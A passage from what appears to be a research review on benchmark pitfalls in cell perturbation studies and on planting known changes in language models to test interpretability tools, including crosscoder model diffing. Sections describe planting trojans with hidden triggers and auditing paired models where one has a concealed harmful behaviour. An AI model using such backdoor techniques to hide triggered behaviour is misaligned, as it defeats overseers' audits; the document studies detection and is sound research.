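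To correct for this, the team again turned to knockouts of genes that the cells weren't expressing. Whatever such knockouts on the same arm have in common probably comes from the cut. For each gene $g$ on arm $a$, they subtracted the average profile of the set $U_a$ of unexpressed genes on that arm:

$$\tilde{x}_g = x_g-\frac{1}{|U_a|}\sum_{u\in U_a}x_u$$

After the correction, recovery of known relationships within arms went down and recovery between arms went up. Only about 4% of the known relationships were within an arm, so the overall score stayed the same or improved. Presumably the truncation had put pairs of neighbouring genes in some of the top places and kept out more informative pairs. One average per arm can't be exactly right for every gene, because a cut near the centromere removes a longer piece, but it removed most of the bias.

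The same problem affected the Cancer Dependency Map, a public resource that records how the loss of each gene affects the survival of hundreds of cancer cell lines. EPAS1 is a gene that drives some kidney cancers. Four genes between it and the centromere also appeared especially important in those cancers, though the cells barely expressed them. Cutting any of the four would occasionally remove EPAS1 as well, which is probably why they looked important. Lazar and colleagues found nine suspicious genes of this kind across three types of cancer. The Dependency Map's maintainers later adopted a similar correction, and six of the nine no longer stood out. More generally, a technique for making perturbations can have side effects, and perturbations that share them will look related even if their targets are not.

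### Corrections that remove too much

Subtracting a shared effect worked well for chromosome arms because the unexpressed genes gave a reasonable estimate of it. Batch effects are harder to estimate because they can come from the stain, the microscope lamp, cell density or many other things, and nobody records all of them.

*Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared ten correction methods on the JUMP compound data. Its five comparisons ranged from 302 compounds that one laboratory had tested in 13 runs to 82,412 compounds from five laboratories with three kinds of microscope. It used four measures of how well the method removed differences between batches and six of how well the method preserved differences between compounds. The latter six received 60% of the weight in the overall score.

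Ordinary preprocessing was almost enough to correct batch effects within a single laboratory, but across laboratories, a compound's replicates formed a separate cluster for each laboratory without further correction. Harmony and Seurat RPCA were consistently among the best correction methods. Harmony groups similar profiles from several batches, then shifts the batches within each group towards each other. Seurat RPCA finds pairs of profiles from different batches that are each other's nearest neighbours, and treats the difference between them as a batch effect. No method removed the batch effects adequately when there were many compounds and more than one kind of microscope, and the best methods helped most where the least correction was needed.

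A method can also score well on removing batch effects by removing the biology along with them. A simple model shows how. Suppose a profile is the sum of a batch effect $b$, the effect $e_i$ of compound $i$, and some noise. The average profile in the batch is then roughly $b+\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average effect of the compounds tested there. Subtracting it leaves

$$x_i-\bar x\approx e_i-\bar e$$

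This correction removes the batch effect, but it also removes anything the compounds in a batch had in common. If one laboratory tests only compounds that slow cell division and another tests only compounds that don't, the correction will erase the slowing. The methods in the comparison are more sophisticated but have the same problem. Two profiles can be nearest neighbours across batches even though their compounds have different effects, and aligning them then removes a real difference.

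Landmarks are one way to address this. The consortium ran a plate with the same 302 compounds in every batch, and included untreated control wells on its other plates. But good controls don't guarantee a good correction. Sphering, one of the ten methods, estimates its correction from the negative controls alone, so the compounds' effects can't distort the estimate. Even so, it did not clearly improve on ordinary preprocessing in any comparison between laboratories.

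Batch effects do less damage when they are spread evenly over the perturbations. When Arevalo and colleagues went from one kind of microscope to three, using the same 302 compounds, batch-removal scores fell considerably, while scores for preserving biology hardly changed. They conclude that useful patterns can survive strong batch effects as long as the batches don't coincide with the biological differences of interest. But they mostly tested how well methods found replicates of the same compound, and a method could do that well while blurring the weaker resemblance between two compounds with the same target.

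Several of the methods, including Harmony, also have to reprocess the entire dataset whenever new profiles arrive, so adding a laboratory can change the other laboratories' results. With any method, if researchers apply different perturbations under different conditions, correcting for the conditions will also remove part of the perturbations' effects.

### Two Connectivity Maps that disagree

Even when a label names the right drug and target, the recorded effect may not appear when someone repeats the experiment. Lim and Pavlidis (2021) tested this in *Evaluation of connectivity map shows limited reproducibility in drug repositioning* by comparing the two versions of the Connectivity Map, which have many drugs in common but used different measurement technologies.

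Lim and Pavlidis took 588 signatures (lists of the genes that responded most to a drug) from the first version and used them to search the second. If the two versions agreed, the same drug should have ranked near the top. It ranked in the top tenth for 17% of the signatures, compared with 10% expected by chance, and ranked first for only five. When they searched the second version with signatures from its own data, the correct drug ranked in the top tenth 83% of the time.

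Part of the gap comes from differences in dose. The 588 comparisons used the highest concentration in the first version, which wasn't always available in the second. With matched concentrations, there were 97 usable signatures and the success rate rose to 38%. Searching the second version with its own data succeeded 85% of the time. The 17% therefore overstates the disagreement, but 38% is still low for the same drug at the same dose.

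The underlying profiles agreed very little. For 109 conditions that both versions contained, the average rank correlation between the versions was 0.05 to 0.11, depending on how Lim and Pavlidis processed the data. Replicates within each version didn't agree much better. Even when they took the best-matching pair of replicates for every condition, the average correlation stayed below 0.14.

The main reason seems to be that many of the drugs had little effect on these cells at the doses used. Profiles with more changed genes were more reproducible, and raising the dose often improved reproducibility. Vorinostat, which had a strong effect, gave similar results in both versions. When a drug has a weak effect, the ranking of genes by how much they changed mostly reflects noise, so a second experiment will produce a different ranking.

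Lim and Pavlidis tried to determine which version was more reliable by comparing both with a third dataset, which shared 12 drugs with them. The third dataset agreed with neither version on 11 of those drugs. The twelfth was vorinostat, on which the two versions already agreed, so the comparison couldn't settle the question.

This also matters for published discoveries. One team searched the first version for drugs that promote bone formation and confirmed experimentally that the top result, parbendazole, does. With the same input, the second version ranked parbendazole 142nd out of 628. Dexamethasone, a drug already known to have this effect, ranked second in the first version and ninth in the second. The experiment shows that parbendazole works, but not how often the map's other suggestions would. Lim and Pavlidis suspect that researchers are less likely to publish failures.

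They recommend using longer signatures and placing less confidence in any drug that the second version can't find even from its own profile. They also advise testing some low-ranked drugs alongside the high-ranked ones, because the ranking is only useful if the high-ranked drugs succeed more often.

Benchmark designers can apply the same caution to their answer key. In *Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language*, Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions about whether silencing one gene changes the activity of another, and in which direction. They kept only answers that passed strict limits on statistical significance or on consistency between replicates. This makes the answers more dependable, but the score mostly covers effects clear enough to measure. Without such checks, a correct record of which gene was silenced is a poor guide to effects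 too weak to measure reliably.

### High scores from a shared shift

The last error can occur even when the labels are correct and the effects are reproducible. Several groups have built deep neural networks to predict how cells would respond to untested gene perturbations. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes in gene activity, both relative to untreated control cells. A high correlation seems to mean that the network has learned something about the perturbed gene.

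Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, tested three such networks on ten datasets. One of the networks was scGPT, which Kendiukhov later examined with sparse autoencoders. Their baseline predicted the average of all the perturbed cells in the training data for every new perturbation, regardless of which gene was involved. For single-gene perturbations, this baseline had a higher correlation than all three networks on every dataset when the score covered all genes.

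It is possible to see why by splitting the observed change for perturbation $p$ into a part $s$ that all the perturbations share and a part $d_p$ that is specific to it:

$$\Delta_p=s+d_p$$

The baseline always predicts something close to $s$. If the two parts are at right angles, the cosine between that prediction and the observed change is

$$\cos(s,\Delta_p)=\frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert d_p\rVert^2}}$$

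When the shared and specific parts are equally large, the baseline's cosine similarity is about 0.71, even though it contains no information about the specific part. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each profile's own average, so the baseline also scores high on correlation for the same reason.

Shared shifts can arise because the experimenters chose genes with related functions, as in a widely used dataset about how cells handle badly folded proteins, or because many different perturbations provoke the same general reaction. For example, in one large screen, 46% of the perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of the controls, probably because chromosome damage had stopped them from dividing. Across the ten datasets, the size of the shared shift correlated with the networks' scores, at 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS.

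Viñas Torné and colleagues instead measured each change from the average of the perturbed cells, which removes most of $s$ and leaves $d_p$. All the methods then scored poorly on new single-gene perturbations, with scGPT slightly ahead. They also checked whether a prediction was closer to the true result of its own perturbation than to the results of others. On average the networks barely beat the baseline, but scGPT did better on some groups of genes, such as those for the cell's protein-making machinery, and could partly predict which perturbations would make chromosomes unstable.

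Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, reached a similar result with a different score. They measured the distance between predicted and observed gene activity, which doesn't use the control cells as a reference. In one test, seven networks had to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. The baseline simply added the two separate effects:

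$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

where $y_0$ is the activity in control cells. Every network had a larger error than this sum. The networks were also no better at finding pairs with a surprising joint effect than a baseline that always predicted no change. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the networks' developers to check the code, which makes a simple mistake in running them less likely.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested single genes that were absent from the training data, and no network consistently beat the average response or a small linear model. Information from real perturbations did help. A linear model trained on a screen in one cell line predicted the effects in another better than any of the networks. They think some earlier comparisons were too easy. In one of them, the linear model seems to have been set up to predict no change for any new gene.

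In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) describe another simple method that outperforms the leading networks. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the finding to a related task, in which a known treatment is applied to a new group of cells. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that large pretrained networks do better on some newer measures, and advises choosing a measure to suit the intended use.

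Models can also use shortcuts other than a shared shift. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, studied three versions of a newer system in four cell lines. All three beat the average response, with mean correlations of 0.34 to 0.44 against 0.26, but a linear regression on the same inputs came within 0.04 of each version. For perturbations whose true effects were unlike anything in the training data, their correlations fell to between 0.07 and 0.14, and the regression did better than all three.

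The networks predicted the effect of perturbing the gene RPL6 well because the training data included similar genes. RPL6 encodes part of the ribosome, which makes proteins, and other ribosomal genes in the training data had similar effects. The networks failed on SNAPC5, which had no close match there. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the distance from each prediction to the nearest response seen in training, and trusting the prediction less as that distance grows. The distance correlated with the accuracy of individual predictions, with a rank correlation magnitude of 0.81, and it can be calculated before the experiment is run. Without this kind of comparison or a suitable baseline, a method can score well by predicting what the test cases share with each other or with its training data, even if it captures little of what makes each one different.

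## What each way of modifying a model makes known

Researchers who modify a language model can know more about the change than biologists know about what a drug does to a cell, because they can read and set every weight. How much they know depends on the method. In the best case, they know which components do what. With other methods, they know only where the change is, which direction they added to the activations, or which input should produce which output. Fine-tuning, the most common method, gives them the least information about the inside of the model, though they know the training data and can measure the behaviour.

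One quirk in *The Model Organism Lottery* is that the model tends to favour Italian dishes when a conversation turns to food. The label consists of a trigger (a food context) and a reaction (an Italian dish). Researchers could plant some version of this quirk with any of the methods below, but the claims they could settle using the label would depend on the method.

### Networks with a known mechanism

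*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly match what attention and MLP layers can do. The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations, lists the values each variable can take, and translates each operation into a hand-designed attention or MLP block. It then arranges the blocks in layers, reserves separate directions in the activations for each variable, and fills in the weight matrices.

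One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, an MLP layer sets a variable called is_x to 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages these values up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the model's 14 numbers per token, 12 encode the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the answer.

A compiled Italian-food model would be a toy, such as a program that sets a variable to 1 after the word "dinner" and then outputs "pasta", but its label would be almost complete. If a feature-discovery method reported a direction for "dinner", researchers could compare it with the true direction, component by component. They could also count the variables the method missed, which is impossible with most other labels.

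Compiled models look very little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero. Compiled models also have no superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

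Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks to contain a chosen circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out a computation. During training, they ran the program on one input but replaced the value of is_x with its value from another input. They made the same swap in the network, in the component that was supposed to hold is_x, and penalised any difference between the program's output and the network's.

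This was not enough. The assigned components behaved correctly under every swap, but other components also affected the output, because the training never tested them. Gupta and colleagues therefore added swaps in the components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. In the resulting networks, swapping the outside components' activations or replacing them with averages had little effect on the output. Setting them to zero did have an effect, so even these circuits may not be entirely accurate descriptions of the networks.

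The team tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the collection's 86 networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, although an earlier comparison had found them about equal. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because the team trained them until they passed every swap test. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, so its low score may partly reflect how the team made the networks. But another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

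Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because each network performs only one task and has too few features. Later work has mostly extended the collection to other questions about circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 circuits with 163 annotated components to test whether agents can explain what each component does. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more programs and notes that there is still no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers.

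Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found a way to test feature discovery on natural language. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors. Most neurons also seem to have a clear meaning. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

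They compared a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the layer's output, with a transcoder, which learns to predict that output from the layer's input. For each true vector $v_i$, they found the most similar learned vector $r_j$ and averaged the cosines over all $N$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. The order stayed the same when the team changed the number of active features or used other variants of the two methods. But a transcoder has almost the same form as the layer it was imitating here, and the team gave it the same width and number of active units. Its advantage might be smaller on a model that isn't built like a transcoder.

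These networks generally aren't altered copies of an existing model, so on their own they can test feature discovery but not model diffing. To test model diffing, researchers would need pairs of networks, such as two compiled from programs that differ in one line.

### Changes in a known place

Researchers can also restrict a change to chosen weights in a real language model. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly picked a small share of the MLP neurons and fine-tuned only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used five methods to try to find the neurons.

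All five methods did much better than chance. When the fact was in 0.1% of the neurons and a method could name 0.5% of all neurons, the best method found more than 80% of the correct ones in three of the four models. Random guessing would find about 0.5% of the correct ones.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to unlearning, which tries to remove specific information from a trained model. The researchers divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. During further training, text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the model's weights. The researchers could then check whether unlearning methods altered the weights that held the information.

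The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set had changed more, or in a more relevant way, than one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller of the two models, the most precise of three existing methods scored only 0.515, even though it was good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. A simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915, and the addresses it erased were harder to restore with further training.

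Boglioni and colleagues fixed the locations in advance because, if they had used one localization method to decide where the information was, the score would only have measured how well other methods agreed with it.

In the Italian-food case, researchers could instil the preference by training only 0.1% of the neurons. They could then use the label to check a claim that the change is in a particular neuron, but not to learn what that neuron represents. The behaviour would also still depend heavily on the frozen weights, including for recognising that a prompt is about dinner. So a method that reported a food feature outside the trained neurons could be right about how the model produces the behaviour but wrong about where the change was.

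Ablation, or removing components, also makes the location of a change known. Researchers might try to produce the preference by switching off neurons that seem to promote other cuisines. They would know exactly which neurons they had switched off, but the role of those neurons would still be a hypothesis. The record also has to specify what replaced the missing activations, since zeros and averages gave different results even in the networks that Gupta and colleagues built.

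### A vector of known content

Adding a vector to the activations changes the model without changing any weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a common way to make such a vector for a concept $c$. The researchers record the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about $c$" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated nouns:

$$v_c = h_c-\bar h$$

They did this for 500 concepts, usually adding four times the vector at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) added a vector at one of ten token positions and tested whether the model could report which one. All three models tested did better than the 10% expected from guessing. A label for this kind of modification can list the concept, layer, position and strength.

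These tests need careful controls. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes trials with no added vector, to check whether models report an injected thought when there is none. Such trials don't rule out every false positive. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), adding a vector made a small model more likely to say yes when asked whether it had detected an injected thought. But this was entirely due to a general shift towards "yes", which also made the model more likely to say yes to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

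Known vectors can also be used to test tools that explain directions. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), each method produced eight texts per vector, and a judge model used them to pick the vector's concept from ten candidates. On 334 vectors, the judge was right 95.8% of the time with the paper's own method, and 92.8%, 85.3% and 61.4% of the time with three others. Steering the model with the vector and showing the judge the output gave 85.6%, so two of the four methods were no better than this baseline.

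For Italian food, the vector would be the activations for "Tell me about Italian food" minus the average. If a method reported a direction for Italian food at that layer, its cosine with the added vector would show how close the two were. However, the prompt differs from the others in more than its cuisine, so the vector may also represent food in general, Italy, or the fact that the subject has two words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested its vectors by steering with them before using them, and the "cat" vector made the model talk about cats. This shows that the vector includes the concept but doesn't rule out other content.

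A more basic limitation is that the model didn't learn this change. Success shows that a method can recognise a direction somebody added, perhaps at a strength the model would never produce itself, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find features the model has learned.

### A known trigger and output

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted association between a trigger and an unexpected output. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by altering a small part of its training data. Some triggers were small pictures pasted into an image, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Others were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and the rest were ordinary objects already in the photograph.

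Most of the 16 tools tested for highlighting the parts of an image responsible for a decision did little or no better than a simple edge detector, even on images that contained the trigger. Nine other tools generated or selected images that should produce the planted output. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked when the trigger was a visual style.

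The labels are less exact than they look because the trojans did not all work equally reliably. The pasted pictures worked at least 92% of the time, but a fork produced the planted answer "cicada" in only 31% of cases. A tool may therefore miss the fork partly because the association is weak. Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which could make them easier to find than real bugs. Good results on trojans may therefore not carry over to real bugs, though poor results are still discouraging.

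A later project, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, turned this into a game with pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden harmful behaviour, the other was trained only on harmless data, and the two performed almost equally well on harmless inputs. When investigators had hints, methods based on adversarial attacks identified the compromised image classifier every time. For language models, the effective methods also needed hints about which inputs to try.

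A model with an Italian-food trojan might recommend Italian dishes only when the user mentions an umbrella. An evaluator could use the label to confirm a report that the trigger is "umbrella", or to refute a report that it is "bicycle". If a method reported that the trigger was rainy weather, the evaluator would have to try "raincoat" before marking the answer wrong, since the model may have learned a broader trigger than the researchers intended. The label doesn't include how the model gets from the trigger to the recommendation.

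### Known data and measured behaviour

Most model organisms come from fine-tuning, for which there are several methods. The simplest is training on demonstrations, which are conversations that show the behaviour, such as one where a user asks what to cook tonight and the answer suggests lasagne. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer.

Synthetic documents are texts, written by another language model, that convey the behaviour indirectly. Those in *The Model Organism Lottery* included news articles, advertisements and résumés. The model being modified trains on them as ordinary text, so it may never see an example of a user asking for a recipe and getting an Italian one.

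Preference pairs contain two answers to the same prompt, such as one that recommends lasagne and one that recommends a curry. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the model in training and the model it started from. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. The *Lottery* team usually did this after the model's normal training. In one version, they instead repeated a stage of the original training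 with some of its data altered. For Italian food, this meant rewriting existing answers.

In distillation, a model that already has the behaviour (the teacher) answers a set of prompts, and a clean model (the student) trains on the answers. *Lottery* used a different base model for the student because a teacher can pass on traits to a closely related student through data that seem unrelated to them. The student never sees the data that gave the teacher its preference, so we can learn even less about the student's internals from the record of that data.

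The team adjusted the training so that most versions of a quirk had expression rates within six percentage points of the rate for the version that repeated a stage of the original training. Across the trained models, the behaviour appeared where it shouldn't in an average of 0.14% of responses. Even with matched rates, some versions were much easier to interpret than others.

With these measurements, researchers can use the label to confirm that the model favours Italian dishes when food comes up, and to refute a report that it favours French food or brings up lasagne in conversations about tax. But if a sparse autoencoder has an entry that becomes active on Italian recipes, the label doesn't show whether the model's preference depends on that entry.

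### Why a known training set doesn't give a known feature

Training a model on Italian food may not create an Italian-food feature, so a method that doesn't find one hasn't necessarily failed. The subject of the training is sometimes easy to read from the activations, as with the model fine-tuned on cake baking, but even then the behaviour may not depend on that information.

As a simple example, suppose the model's preference for pasta over curry is a sum,

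$$s=\sum_i a_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $a_i$ is how strongly it favours pasta. Suppose also that training raises $s$ by 2. It could do this by adding a new feature. It could also take an existing feature for Italy, with an activity of 1, and raise its weight from 1 to 3. Or a hundred features could each contribute an extra 0.02, in which case none of them would look important. The change could even come from an unexpected feature, such as one for comfort food, if most of the Italian dishes in the training data were of that kind. The training data say what should happen to $s$, but they don't determine the individual terms.

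Real networks have this kind of freedom. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the extra penalty, components outside the intended circuit did part of the computation, even though the training specified which components should do it. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't specify the components at all.

In another example, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense layer to reproduce what their sparse layer computed, and found that each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 neurons from the original. The original features may still exist in the copy as directions, but if the original layer had a single neuron for loud noises, we shouldn't expect to find one in the copy.

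The two examples show that the same behaviour can have different internal causes, so researchers can't infer the cause from the training data alone. Because both examples come from small networks trained to imitate something else, they don't show how often fine-tuning a large model reuses old features or creates new ones.

### What causal tests can add

One reply is that researchers can test the reported feature directly. If a method reports a direction $\phi$ of length 1 for Italian food, they can remove it from the activations:

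$$h' = h-(\phi^\top h)\,\phi$$

If the expression rate then fell from 80% to the base model's 10% while answers on other subjects stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the preference depends on something along that direction, even without a label for the mechanism.

Chang and colleagues found some support for using tests like this to compare methods. Besides planting new facts, they used text that the models had memorised during their original training, for which nobody knew the right neurons. They switched off the neurons that each method identified and measured how much of the text the model forgot. The five methods ranked in the same order as in the test with known locations. This is encouraging, but five methods are not many, and the tests agreed only on their order, not on how accurate each one is.

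The same experiment shows why a large effect doesn't establish that a feature is specific. In the largest model tested, switching off the 0.5% of neurons chosen by the best method reduced accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target text and by 14.7 points on other memorised text. The method may have picked some wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for several texts. Similarly, removing an Italian-food direction could stop a model from recommending lasagne by damaging its ability to talk about food.

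Successfully steering the fine-tuned model with a direction doesn't show that fine-tuning made use of it. Adding an Italian-food direction would probably make the base model recommend lasagne too, since it already represents Italian food. A better test would replace the fine-tuned model's activity along the direction with its value in the base model and see whether the preference for Italian food disappears.

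Even then, the direction might not be the right one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on behaviour. For small changes, adding $v$ to the activations changes the output by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each activation. If some other vector $n$ has no effect, so that $Jn=0$, then

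$$J(v+n)=Jv$$

If researchers measure only the probability of an Italian recommendation on one prompt, $J$ has a single row. With 4,000 activations, 3,999 independent directions then leave the result unchanged. If $n$ is one of these directions, as long as $v$ and at right angles to it, then $v+n$ has the same effect as $v$, but its cosine with $v$ is only 0.71. Measuring more behaviours on more prompts rules out some alternatives, but the paper found that the problem persisted across models, traits and types of prompt.

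A negative result can also mislead. If a hundred features each contribute a little, removing any one may make no visible difference, even though all of them are part of the mechanism. Chang and colleagues chose neurons by switching them off one at a time, and similarly found that the individual effects did not reliably predict the effect of switching off many together.

Causal tests also apply only to the features a method reports, so they can show that a reported direction matters but not how many important features the method missed. Counting the missed features requires a label that lists the important ones, and so far such labels exist mainly for small networks built for the purpose.

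## Testing learned feature dictionaries on planted changes

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders learn their dictionaries from activations, so testing them doesn't always require a network. Researchers can choose a set of features, generate artificial activations from them, and count how many features the method recovers. They can also run the method on a model with a planted behaviour. This provides real activations, but a less complete record of which features the method should find. Researchers have tested crosscoders in both ways.

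### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder takes the activations of two models on the same text, usually from the same layer. Call them $h^A$ for the base model and $h^B$ for the modified one. From both together it computes a single strength for each feature $j$:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j^A\cdot h^A+e_j^B\cdot h^B+b_j)$$

The vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$ come from training, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds both models' activations from the same strengths, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model:

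$$\hat h^A=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^A+c^A \qquad \hat h^B=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^B+c^B$$

A feature for refusal thus has one strength on a given prompt, but it can add a long vector to one model's activations and a short one to the other's. In the original version, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe it in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h^A-\hat h^A\rVert^2+\lVert h^B-\hat h^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)$$

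The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The last is an L1 penalty on each active feature, proportional to the feature's strength and the lengths of its decoder vectors.

Penalizing the sum of the two vectors' lengths encourages features that belong to one model. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 0.1. Shortening the second vector by 0.01 reduces the sum by 0.01, but it would reduce the length of both vectors joined together, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, by only about 0.001. This penalty therefore keeps shrinking a short vector until it reaches zero.

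To decide whether a feature is exclusive to one model, researchers compare the lengths after training:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert-\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A\rVert,\lVert d_j^B\rVert)}+1\right)$$

This relative norm is 0.55 if the lengths are 0.9 in the base model and 1 in the modified one, and 0.95 if they are 0.1 and 1. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as shared if its relative norm is from 0.4 to 0.6, exclusive to the modified model if it is above 0.9, and exclusive to the base model if it is below 0.1.

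The measure ignores direction, so two decoder vectors of equal length score 0.5 even if they are at right angles. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and found that many features counted as shared had decoder vectors with a cosine near zero. The paper concludes that the standard crosscoder overestimates what very different models have in common. That may be right, but separately trained models could also represent the same concept in unrelated directions, so a low cosine alone doesn't show that a feature isn't shared.

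### Features that only look new

The opposite error, counting a feature as new when the base model already has it, matters more for fine-tuned models. Minder and colleagues trace this error to the L1 penalty, which can cause it in two ways.

They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. Suppose that a concept, whenever it is present, adds a vector of length 1 to the modified model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's, in the same direction. Fix the feature's strength at 1 and let $\lambda=0.8$. For a model in which the true length is $t$, the best decoder length $w$ minimises

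$$(t-w)^2+0.8\,w$$

which gives $w=t-0.4$, or zero if that is negative. The decoder lengths come out as 0.6 for the modified model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is then exactly 1, and the concept looks entirely new, although the base model has it at 30% of the strength. The missing part ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

Latent Decoupling can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds $\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda$ to the loss. The crosscoder could instead learn two features, one for each model, that are active at the same time. These add $\lambda(1+0)+\lambda(0+1)$, also $2\lambda$, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns two features, fine-tuning would seem to have removed one concept and added another.

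Minder and colleagues check for both problems with a method called Latent Scaling. For a feature that seems new, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits some target $y$ over many texts $x_i$:

$$\min_\beta\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^B-y_i\rVert^2$$

The target for detecting shrinkage is what remains of a model's activations after the crosscoder has rebuilt them without feature $j$. In the example above, the remainder has length 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the modified one. With a decoder vector of length 0.6, the best multiples are 0.5 and about 1.67, and their ratio is 0.3. The target for detecting decoupling is the reconstruction, and this ratio will be high if other features have rebuilt the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the modified model if the shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio is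 below 0.5. The feature in the example would fail because its shrinkage ratio is 0.3.

To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ texts, it keeps the $n\times k$ strongest feature activations, weighted by decoder length, and sets the others to zero. The rule doesn't penalize decoder length, so nothing pushes a weak but useful decoder vector to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two features would take up two of the limited places where one would do.

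They tried both versions on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat-tuned counterpart. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time. The L1 version produced 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the Latent Scaling check. The BatchTopK version produced only 134, and nearly all passed. It also did better when the team compared equal numbers of features. More of its 3,176 features with the highest relative norm passed than of the L1 version's 3,176, whatever the threshold. Two models from the Llama 3 family gave similar results.

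A causal test supports this. The team added features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. On the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 version, the half with the lower relative norm did better. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead gave a set that worked nearly as well as the best BatchTopK features. So the L1 crosscoder had learned some important features that couldn't be identified by relative norm, the usual measure.

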